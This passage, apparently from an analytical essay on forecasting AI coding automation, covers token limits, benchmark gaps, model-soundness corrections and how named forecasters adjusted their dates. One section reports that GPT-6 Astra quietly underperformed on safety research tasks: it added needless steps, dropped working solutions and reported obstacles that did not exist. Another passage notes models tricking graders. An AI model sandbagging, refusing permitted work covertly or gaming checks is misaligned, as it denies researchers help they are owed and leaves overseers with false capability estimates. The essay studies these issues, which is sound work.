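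Small differences between scaffolds may also be noise. After OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores, a spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

### How much computation a test allows

Most tests limit how much computation a model can spend on a task, often by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, raised its limit to 50 million tokens for some of its hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded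 only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

A low token limit lowers the level of measured capability because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of its simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The limit also changes the slope of the capability trend because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

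AISI explained in May 2026 that it used the low limit because, without it, models succeeded so often on its existing tasks that it could not calculate their horizons. But the higher limit is more relevant to what people could do with these models. In the March study, a run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, whereas fourteen hours of skilled work at $150 an hour would cost $2,100.

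More tokens don't help equally everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with these average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
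| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual token limits were already high. Similarly, METR raised Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. HealthBench hardly gained even from a very low starting point, which suggests that extra tokens help little when a model can't check its own answers.

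Some of the larger gains would be hard to use in practice. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a question and gave it credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, these retries added 9 points without feedback and 25 with feedback on whether each answer was correct. Someone with an open question has no answer key to check attempts against, but a thorough set of tests gives a programmer something close to one, so the higher figure is more realistic for that kind of work.

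### Models that work below their ability

A model may also do less than it can. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

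OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's November report. The tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

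Open refusals explained little of Astra's six-point gap, which was still 5 points without them. Removing the runs in which Astra decided, in its written reasoning, to withhold help left a gap of 4.7 points. The gap fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This is a correlation, since the tasks that prompt doubts may differ in other ways, but two other results also point to excessive caution. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. When OpenAI subtracted one training dataset's changes from the finished model, performance on the safety tasks improved and the gap disappeared, so the model already had the ability to do them.

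If the grading items behave like METR's tasks, with the β of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, a drop from 16% to 10% corresponds to roughly 0.9 doublings of the time horizon, or three months of progress at the current pace. A forecaster who had tested Astra only on safety research would have underestimated its capability by that much. The same could happen with tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a model might also have doubts about that work.

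OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, for example to hide its abilities or influence whether OpenAI released it. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who suggested that the model found the tasks sketchy but did not want to refuse openly. OpenAI could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. The possibility of unwritten motives also makes reviewing a model's reasoning a weaker check. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Such a review would find no explicit decision in Astra's reasoning for most of its gap.

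### Errors in level and errors in slope

A constant elicitation gap makes a forecast predict dates that are too late, but doesn't change its slope. A constant lag between internal and public models has the same effect. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and tests always show one-eighth of the true horizon, models pass each threshold three doublings, or 10.8 months, before the tests show it.

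A growing gap also lowers the measured slope. Suppose tests are accurate at first but understate the horizon fourfold 24 months later. The true horizon doubles about 6.7 times in that period, but the tests miss two of those doublings and show only 4.7, or one every 5.1 months.

If tests now show a horizon of 27 hours, a forecaster who trusts both that figure and its measured growth rate will expect a horizon of one working year in 32 months. But the true horizon is already 108 hours, and at its true growth rate it will reach one working year in 15 months. Correcting only the current horizon or only the growth rate gives about 22 months.

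AISI's data show both errors. The rise from 2 to 14 hours is about 2.8 doublings. AISI earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 under the low limit. If that pace also held for the past year's models, a 60% steeper trend would double the horizon every 2.9 months. An 80% horizon of one working month on hacking tasks would then be 30 months away by the low-limit figures and less than 11 months away by the higher-limit figures.

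Whether a forecaster should correct the level depends on how they chose the threshold. If they decided that AC needs a measured horizon of one year by looking at how METR's scores relate to usefulness at work, the threshold already includes any constant gap, and correcting for it again would make the forecast too early. If they chose one year because real software projects take that long, the threshold doesn't account for the gap. A gap that changes over time affects both forecasts.

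### When tests overstate useful ability

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. One cause is contamination, when a model has trained on the test's questions or answers and can partly rely on memory. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the FrontierMath problems used in the study. If only the newer models trained on them, contamination exaggerates the pace of progress as well as the latest score.

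Models can also satisfy a grader without doing the task. METR found many cases of cheating in its review of GPT-5. In its later comparison of scaffolds, it used an AI system to scan every run for cheating, and a person checked whatever the system flagged. Suppose a model honestly solves 40% of eight-hour tasks and tricks the grader on another 10%. A tester who counted both would report a 50% horizon of eight hours. If β is 0.6, counting only the honest solutions gives a horizon of about five hours.

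Random noise can also look like ability. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%.

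The largest source of overstatement is probably the difference between tidy test tasks and ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledged in 2025. No task involved dealing with other agents, and few penalized mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. METR also rated its tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that they averaged 3.2 and that none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly consistent results at different levels of messiness, but it had no tasks in the upper half of the scale.

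Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This is a fair warning against using benchmark scores to judge how well AI does real work now, but it is less convincing about how fast AI is improving, given how OpenAI's agents have improved on the company's own research tasks. If AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its benchmark scores, as the commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, then a forecast based on benchmarks also gets the rate of improvement wrong.

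### Putting a distribution on the gap

The errors go in both directions, so a forecaster can give each its own distribution and combine them. Measuring both in doublings of the time horizon makes this easier, because multiplying a horizon by some factor becomes adding or subtracting doublings.

With METR's figure of 27 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time and a threshold of one working year of real company work, the uncorrected date is 22 months away. METR's test of a larger token limit suggests that tests understate capability by close to zero doublings, while AISI's hacking tasks suggest 2.8. A normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 doublings and a standard deviation of 1 covers roughly that range. The commentary's comparison of benchmarks with company work implies that tests overstate capability by about five doublings, but it relies on indirect estimates from two companies. For this overstatement,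 a cautious forecaster might use a mean of 2.5 doublings and a standard deviation of 1.5.

The means add up to 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 doubling, so the true horizon on company work is probably about half the measured one. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 doublings. The median date moves from 22 to 26 months away, with an 80% interval from 18 to 34 months. A single correction of one doubling would give the same median but omit the 16-month spread, which comes entirely from uncertainty about the current horizon.

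The errors may not be independent. Extra tokens help most on tasks whose answers a program can check, and these tasks are also the least like ordinary work. A test built from them could therefore have both a large elicitation gap and a large overstatement, which would partly cancel. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, the interval narrows to 20–32 months.

Uncertainty about the slope needs a separate distribution. Suppose the net gap could shift by up to two doublings in either direction every 24 months. The true doubling time would then be between 2.8 and 5.1 months, and even with no error in today's level, the threshold could be 17 to 32 months away. Testers can narrow this range by running old and new models at the same series of token limits and checking whether the difference between low-limit and high-limit results is larger for the newer models.

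Such tests also help estimate the level, provided the scores stop rising. METR (2026) points out that testers often report the score at which extra spending stops helping, and that no such score exists if the curve never flattens. If the curve is still rising at the highest spending limit, the gap is at least as large as the gain so far, and the forecaster should remove smaller values from the distribution.

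Scores from other benchmarks are harder to use because of the unequal steps that Lewis describes. Starace's 28 points are good evidence that the choice of scaffold matters for Opus 4.7, but we can't convert them into months without also assuming how many months a point on GAIA represents.

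## When the model itself may be wrong, and which way that pushes the date

A forecaster can put a distribution on every input and still be too confident, because the spread of results assumes that the model is right. Suppose a model gives AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030. That figure leaves out the chance that the code has a bug or that the model omits something important. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include that chance. The paper is about remote catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, but its formula works for any calculated probability.

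### A probability that assumes the model is sound

For an event X, the formula is

P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(X | model unsound) × P(model unsound)

The model supplies only P(X | model sound). The forecaster has to supply the chance that the model is sound and a fallback probability, which is the chance of the event if the model is unsound. With a model output of 70%, a 70% chance of soundness and a fallback of 40%, the result is

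0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.12 = 61%

The adjustment equals the chance that the model is unsound times the gap between the model's output and the fallback. Here that is 0.3 × 30 points = 9 points.

Ord and his co-authors were mostly concerned with much smaller probabilities. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same doubts would move a forecast of 70% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so they consider the formula much less useful for moderate probabilities. It still matters for AI timelines, because the chance that a timelines model is seriously wrong is far higher than one in a thousand.

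Ord and colleagues estimate that chance by dividing an argument into its theory, model and calculations. In a timelines forecast, the theory might be that time horizons track the ability to automate coding, the model might be a particular growth curve, and the calculations are the code. A forecaster who is 90% sure of the theory, 85% sure of the model given the theory, and 92% sure of the code should be 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.92 ≈ 70% sure that all three are right. In the *AI 2027* timelines model, an interpolation bug was a calculation error, and leaving out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements was a model error.

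Small doubts also add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found and repaired a gap in the argument.

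Whether a model is sound depends on the question, so a forecaster should ask how likely it is to be sound for the particular question being asked. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough to aim a spacecraft but not to calculate an electron's orbit. Similarly, a timelines model might be good enough for judging whether AC is likely by 2035 but useless for choosing between 2028 and 2029.

### Where a fallback probability could come from

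The fallback is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and it can matter a lot. The table starts from a model output of 70%.

| Chance the model is sound | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 40% | Fallback of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| 70% | 52% | 61% | 73% |
| 50% | 40% | 55% | 75% |

Halstead made an adjustment of this kind in August 2026. With Halstead's inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

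Halstead didn't use the formula, but we can work backwards from the cuts to the fallbacks they imply. If the model had a 70% chance of being sound, the fallbacks would be about 37% by 2030 and 57% by 2035. With an 80% chance, they would be 20% and 40%. With a chance above 86%, even a fallback of zero would leave the 2030 figure above 60%, so if the cuts came only from doubt about the model, it must have had at least a one in seven chance of being unsound. Some of Halstead's reasons were more specific, including rough data on the growth of computing power, so general doubt may explain only part of the change.

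A prior like Davidson's, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at only a few per cent, is a possible fallback, but it leaves out everything AI systems can already do, and AGI is a harder milestone than AC. A forecaster who doubts the AI Futures Project's growth curve still knows that AI agents write most of the code at the leading companies.

Surveys are another candidate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A fallback that moves by 69 years with the wording of the question is not much of an anchor. The same post cites an aggregate of forecasting sites that gave AGI even odds by 2030. Those forecasters may have read the AI Futures Project's work, though, in which case a mistake in the model has already affected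 the fallback that is supposed to guard against it. (How to combine forecasters who have influenced one another is a problem for any pooled forecast.)

A simpler model makes a good fallback when the forecaster knows which part of the complicated one is doubtful. Someone who mainly distrusts superexponential growth can use the exponential version instead, which in December 2025 put Kokotajlo's date for AC five years later. Switching models doesn't correct mistakes that both versions share.

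The adjustment also depends on how the model is likely to have failed. Suppose that, if the model is unsound, there is a two-thirds chance that it misses an obstacle, which would leave a 20% chance of AC by 2030, and a one-third chance that it misses a source of speed, which would make the chance 80%. The fallback probability is then ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40%. Two forecasters who agree that the model has a 30% chance of being unsound can therefore adjust its forecast in opposite directions if they disagree about what it probably left out.

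### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

Another response to doubt about a model is to build several and compare them. The AI Futures Project's model simulates the growth of effective compute, and AC arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. Nobody can measure that level directly, so the group originally inferred it from time horizons, by extending the relationship between horizon and effective compute to the horizon the forecaster thought AC needed. In August 2026 it added two more methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

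In the full uplift method, the model combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour, which lets it predict an uplift for every level of effective compute. The forecaster enters today's uplift and how long its excess over 1 takes to double. From these two numbers, the model calculates how quickly AI is taking over coding tasks and when AI would be worth more to the company than its human programmers, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess the threshold.

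Lifland and colleagues gave this method the most weight, mainly because its threshold is less uncertain. They set AC at an uplift of 20 in their simple version, while in the full model it is 32 in the median case. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays AC by only three and a half months. By comparison, raising the required time horizon from one month to 100 years delays it by about three years at the current pace.

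Uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic staff gave an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Mythos Preview was also ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

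Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. At 3.5 months, the simple version would have put AC in November 2027 instead of May 2028.

The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its models' ECI scores. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and scores were rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. The forecasters expected this growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If a company earned $50 billion a year and AC corresponded to $1 trillion a year (both invented figures), the company would reach that level in 16 months with tenfold annual growth and 22 months with fivefold. Companies can also raise revenue without better models, for example by using more of their computing power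 to serve customers, which the fitted curve doesn't account for.

### How much is agreement worth?

For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, and saw the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

A fourth calculation started from the *AI 2027* scenario, which came out in April 2025 and placed AC about 21 months later. By August 2026 Kokotajlo thought events were moving at around 75% of the scenario's pace, which stretches 21 months to 28 and puts AC in mid-2027. At 60% of the pace, AC would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo's final forecast was one month earlier than the model's and slightly narrower.

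Ord and colleagues agree in principle that further arguments can reduce doubt, provided they are independent. Their example is a safety study of whether the Large Hadron Collider might produce a dangerous black hole, in which each argument covers a case where the previous one fails. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would quickly decay. If those theories were wrong, a stable black hole produced by cosmic rays would probably keep its electric charge, which would have stopped it inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth survives. If that was wrong too, dense stars would have captured similar black holes and been destroyed, yet astronomers can see old ones.

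If each of the three AC methods has a 30% chance of being unsound and they fail independently, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.3³, or 2.7%. With the 40% fallback, a shared output of 70% then falls only to 69%. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a flaw common to all three, and that otherwise each has a 12.5% chance of failing independently. Each method is still 30% likely to be unsound, but the chance that all three are unsound is now about 20%. The forecast falls to 64%, only three points above the 61% from a single method.

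All three August methods place AC at some level of effective compute, then use the same projections of computing power, staff and automation to convert that level into a date. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. Halstead noted that the group had not updated its input data since December.

The measures also share a common cause. A better coding agent completes longer tasks, speeds up programmers and brings in more customers, so it improves the horizon, uplift and revenue trends at once. The three trends are therefore partly the same evidence measured in different units.

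The same person also chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo used slower growth than the data showed for both uplift and revenue. Each choice was defensible, but someone who already expects AC around 2028 may find assumptions that lead to that date more plausible, even without calculating the result. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias. The forecasters acknowledged the risk and said they had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model implied before setting the uplift numbers.

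The forecasters' results suggest that who makes the forecast matters more than which method they use. Kokotajlo's three methods roughly agreed, but the three forecasters, who all used those methods, gave medians for AC that spanned more than two years. Some of that spread comes from their adjustments to the model's output.

Agreement between methods can be a sign of shared error. Suppose three methods each estimate a date with a standard deviation of 12 months. If their errors are independent, the difference between any two estimates has a standard deviation of 17 months, so it would be surprising for all three to be close together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation falls to under 8 months. Close agreement is therefore more likely when the methods share their mistakes. Averaging the three estimates would reduce the standard deviation from 12 months to 7 if the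 errors were independent, but only to 11 with a correlation of 0.8.

Kokotajlo narrowed the forecast only slightly, so any mistake in doing so was small. But the agreement between the methods did not prevent the surprise in November. Kokotajlo's distribution combined all three methods, and Lifland and colleagues reported that it had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's evidence implied. A better test would be to have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's choices.

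### Missing obstacles

Doubt about a model can move the forecast date earlier or later. Ord and colleagues considered a version of this problem. If an argument implies that a catastrophe is almost impossible, doubting the argument raises the probability, because nearly any other estimate would be higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers a probability that is close to certainty. A forecast of 70% could move either way, depending on what the model is likely to have left out.

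Some omitted factors can only push the date later. Lifland's main example is training data. The group's model assumes that progress on data keeps up with progress on algorithms, but companies might run short of useful data, especially if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute.

Halstead similarly worried that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill. If a company needs both, better technical skill will help less and less. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part were a hundred times as fast, the whole job would go only 4.8 times as fast.

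A milestone such as AC may also have many separate requirements. With five independent requirements, each 80% likely to be met by 2030, the chance of meeting them all by then is 33%. A forecasting model that tracks only one of them would give 80%. This argument is easy to abuse, because splitting any event into enough steps makes it look unlikely. The requirements for AC are also not independent, since the same improvements in AI usually help with several of them. If they were always met together, the chance would still be 80%.

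The last reason to expect delay is that people planning projects tend to imagine each step going well and to overlook some steps entirely. This is a good reason to discount a company's target date but a weaker one to discount a trend, because past growth already includes the delays that nobody foresaw. Halstead applied the same reasoning to AI's untrustworthiness, which has held down uplift all along and so has already slowed the measured trend. Extrapolating the trend will be misleading only if that problem gets worse relative to everything else.

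The AI Futures Project's corrections to the *AI 2027* model mostly moved its dates later. In August 2026 the group also corrected an approximation that would have made AC arrive too early. It added the time needed to train a new model after finding a better method, which slowed the forecast progress after AC.

### Missing sources of speed

Earlier models of AI progress also left out factors that would have made their forecast dates earlier. In 2020, Cotra used estimates of the brain's computation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and got a median date of around 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, in 2023 Davidson added the possibility of AI improving itself, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

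The same article points out that this omission doesn't explain why Cotra's forecast now looks late, because self-improvement had barely started when progress overtook the forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to computing power and algorithms, which both improved faster than expected. With updated figures, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. So adding the missing factor made the forecast about ten years earlier, and correcting the values of factors already in the model moved it roughly another ten. A failed forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's form was wrong.

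The reasoning models that Epoch AI linked to faster progress are a clearer case of a missing accelerator.

A forecasting model can also predict too late a date because it considers only one way of reaching the goal. Many people think AI will need to learn continually on the job, as human employees do, before it can replace them. Kokotajlo took this limitation seriously in December 2025 but suggested ways around it. A company could keep updating its AI with lessons from every copy in use, or give its agents large collections of files as memory. If four independent routes each have a 15% chance of working by some date, the chance that at least one works is 48%.

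Suppose a milestone has four requirements and two independent routes to each, and every route has a 50% chance of working in time. The chance of meeting a given requirement is 75%, and the chance of meeting all four is 32%. A model that includes all four requirements but only one route to each gives 6%, which is much too low, while a model with a single requirement and a single route gives 50%, which is too high.

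The likely direction of error therefore depends on the milestone. AC and SAR require AI to replace a whole group of employees, so one missing ability can delay either. A general speed-up in research is easier to reach, because AI can contribute wherever it is strong. If a model treats AC and the speed-up as points on one trend, the factors it omits will tend to make AC arrive later than forecast and the speed-up earlier. The November surprise was about the speed-up, so it is weaker evidence that forecasts of AC or SAR had been too late by the same amount.

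### Widening without moving the median

When a forecaster can't tell whether the model's omissions make its forecast too early or too late, the natural response is to widen the distribution without moving its median. This still changes the probability of almost every date.

Timelines are often modelled with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is m years and the spread of the logarithm is σ, the chance of arrival within t years is

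P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For a median of 4 years and σ = 0.5, the chance of arrival within one year is Φ(−1.386/0.5) = Φ(−2.77), or 0.3%. With σ = 1.2 it is Φ(−1.16), or 12%.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.3% | 12% |
| Within 2 years | 8% | 28% |
| Within 4 years | 50% | 50% |
| Within 10 years | 97% | 78% |
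| Within 20 years | 99.9% | 91% |
| Most likely moment | 3.1 years | 11 months |
| Average wait | 4.5 years | 8.2 years |

Adding uncertainty makes arrival next year about forty times as likely but nearly doubles the average wait. Someone planning for the coming year would conclude that unknowns make the problem more urgent, while someone planning for the next decade would conclude that they leave more time. Both are right about the same distribution, so a claim that uncertainty favours longer or shorter timelines is misleading unless it names a date.

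In December 2025, Kokotajlo widened his forecast, keeping the median but raising the probability of both extremes. The new forecast gave about a 9% chance of an extremely fast outcome by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

One of Kokotajlo's two more questionable reasons was that it was better to err on the side of caution, which for Kokotajlo meant later dates. But someone preparing for dangerous AI might think it more cautious to assume earlier dates. The consequences of being wrong should affect what people do about a forecast, not the probability itself.

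Kokotajlo also had private information that pointed towards earlier dates, and expected to revise the forecast that way within a few months. A forecaster who expects to revise a forecast in a known direction should already have done so, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later. The AI Futures Project's April update did bring Kokotajlo's median forward by more than a year, although its stated reasons were mostly public test results.

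### Did wide distributions produce *AI 2027*'s early dates?

Widening can also put probability on early dates without good evidence for them. One critic on LessWrong argued, for example, that the early dates in the *AI 2027* timelines model came from the forecasters' wide distributions for doubling times, not from any estimate of how fast AI was improving.

The critic first blamed the lognormal shape and proposed an inverse Gaussian, another right-skewed distribution, with the same mean and variance. Changing the shape made little difference to the range. The widest lognormal had an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months, compared with 0.44 to 18.7 months for the inverse Gaussian. The critic then narrowed the objection to that lognormal, which described the doubling time after AI had mastered the RE-Bench research tasks.

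The narrower objection is a good one. The model's other distribution for doubling times had an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which implies a median of 4.7 months and a σ of 0.5. The wide distribution has a median of 3 months and a σ of 1.4. Its average is longer, at 8 months instead of 5.4, but its 10th percentile is much shorter, at 0.5 months instead of 2.5. It gives a 22% chance that the doubling time is less than a month. With the same median and a σ of 0.5, that chance would be 1.4%, so most of the probability of extremely fast growth came from the distribution's width.

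But the width of the input distributions can't explain the central dates. With every input fixed at its median, which removes that width, the time-horizon version of the model still predicted SC in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. (These aren't the model's overall forecasts because, as the AI Futures Project explains, a date calculated from median inputs can differ considerably from the median of many simulations.) The 20-month difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of growth.

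Lifland gave the same explanation in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The forecast could put full coding automation in 2026 or early 2027 because it gave substantial weight to strongly superexponential growth in the near future. The objection therefore holds for the earliest part of the distribution in one version of the model, but it is wrong about why 2027 looked plausible. The larger problem, which titotal raised, is that the data could not justify the superexponential curve.

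A forecaster can check the early tail of a forecast by asking what would have to be true for the capability to arrive that soon. For example, a doubling time of two weeks would leave little time to train a new model between doublings. If no plausible scenario leads to such an early date, the forecaster should cut the early tail, even if this makes the distribution less symmetrical.

### Lifland's correction for unknown mistakes

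Lifland has usually moved the whole forecast later. For *AI 2027*, one version of the model gave a median of December 2028 for SC, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and missing factors. The AI Futures Project pointed out in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it never asked readers to trust the model completely, and its members combined the model with other evidence.

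By December 2025 Lifland thought the later date had been closer to the truth, and made a similar adjustment to the new model. This moved the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 Lifland still judged that 2030 had been the better forecast for SC, and again moved the model's dates later. This adjustment was smaller than the one for *AI 2027* because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

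Three months later, Lifland thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. SAR requires research judgement as well as coding, so if that forecast is right, the *AI 2027* model's date of December 2028 was probably closer than Lifland's 2030. The August correction, which seemed sensible at the time, would then probably have moved the date the wrong way.

Neither verdict is final. SC had not arrived by August or November, so Lifland could only compare an old forecast with a newer one. An adjustment will look good as long as it agrees with the forecaster's current view, and will look bad again when that view changes.

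The case for lengthening timelines was stronger in 2025 than in 2026. Modellers tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them, so the mistakes they miss are more likely to support what they already believed. The *AI 2027* group expected AC early, so its remaining mistakes were more likely to make the dates too early. By August 2026, two of the three forecasters had medians of 2029 or later, and outside critics had already searched for errors that made the dates too early, so there was less reason to expect the remaining errors to have that effect. Lifland's worry about data was a better argument for delay, because he named a specific obstacle and the direction in which it would move the date.

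### Building omissions into the simulations

Halstead tried a more explicit approach for the time between AC and TED-AI. The group's model doesn't include AI automating chip design, and that automation would make a very long gap unlikely. Halstead therefore capped the gap in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, choosing among the four options at random with equal probability.

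To address the opposite risk, Halstead made the gap at least six months long in a quarter of the simulations. Real research has many steps that have to happen in order, and an idealised model may leave some out.

| Gap in the original simulation | After the adjustment |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% chance of 3 months, 25% chance of 6 months |
| 1 year | 1 year |
| 3 years | 75% chance of 3 years, 25% chance of 2 years |
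| 8 years | 50% chance of 8 years, 25% chance of 5 years, 25% chance of 2 years |

If the original model gave a 40% chance of a gap longer than five years, the caps would cut it to 20%, and the floor would cut a 10% chance of a gap shorter than six months to 7.5%. Accounting for the omissions therefore narrowed this distribution, because the missing factors ruled out some of the extremes.

The particular caps and floors are guesses, and they bunch the results at exactly six months and two, five and ten years. They also apply equally to every simulation, although chip automation would presumably matter more in some than in others. But a reader who disagrees can change one number, such as the chance of a two-year cap, and see how the results change, which is much harder with a general allowance for unknown unknowns.

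Forecasters could treat the date of AC in the same way. Suppose a model gives a lognormal wait with a median of two years and σ = 0.5. The forecaster sees a 30% chance of a data shortage that makes the wait 50% longer, and a 15% chance of a new training method that makes it a third shorter. If the two never occur together, the chance of AC within two years is

0.55 × 50% + 0.30 × 21% + 0.15 × 79% ≈ 46%

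The model alone gives 50%, so accounting for these omissions moves the median slightly later. But the chance of AC within one year rises from 8.3% to 9.2%, because the new method raises it more than the data shortage lowers it. This happens even though the forecaster judged delay twice as likely as acceleration.

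## How wide a forecast should be and how to report it

Besides doubts about their own model, forecasters have a further reason for doubt when other forecasters disagree with them. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

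Ord's argument has three premises:

- Well-informed people disagree about the date by decades.
- None of them can be confident of seeing the matter more clearly than the rest. Of two equally good judges, each is the better one only half the time.
- Each of them should therefore take seriously the dates that the others find plausible.

Each person's distribution should therefore be wide. Ord adds that many of the experts already have wide distributions, including some known for short timelines.

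Ord's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years. Transformative AI is loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI is Ord's main example of a skewed distribution. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this summary understates how informative the forecast is, but is much better than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

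The forecast is much more informative than "no idea" suggests. Ord reads it as giving a 28% chance that TED-AI arrives during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. A government that accepted those numbers would put the chance of TED-AI arriving by January 2033 at 63%, which is plenty of information to start preparing.

### Whether the experts mean the same event

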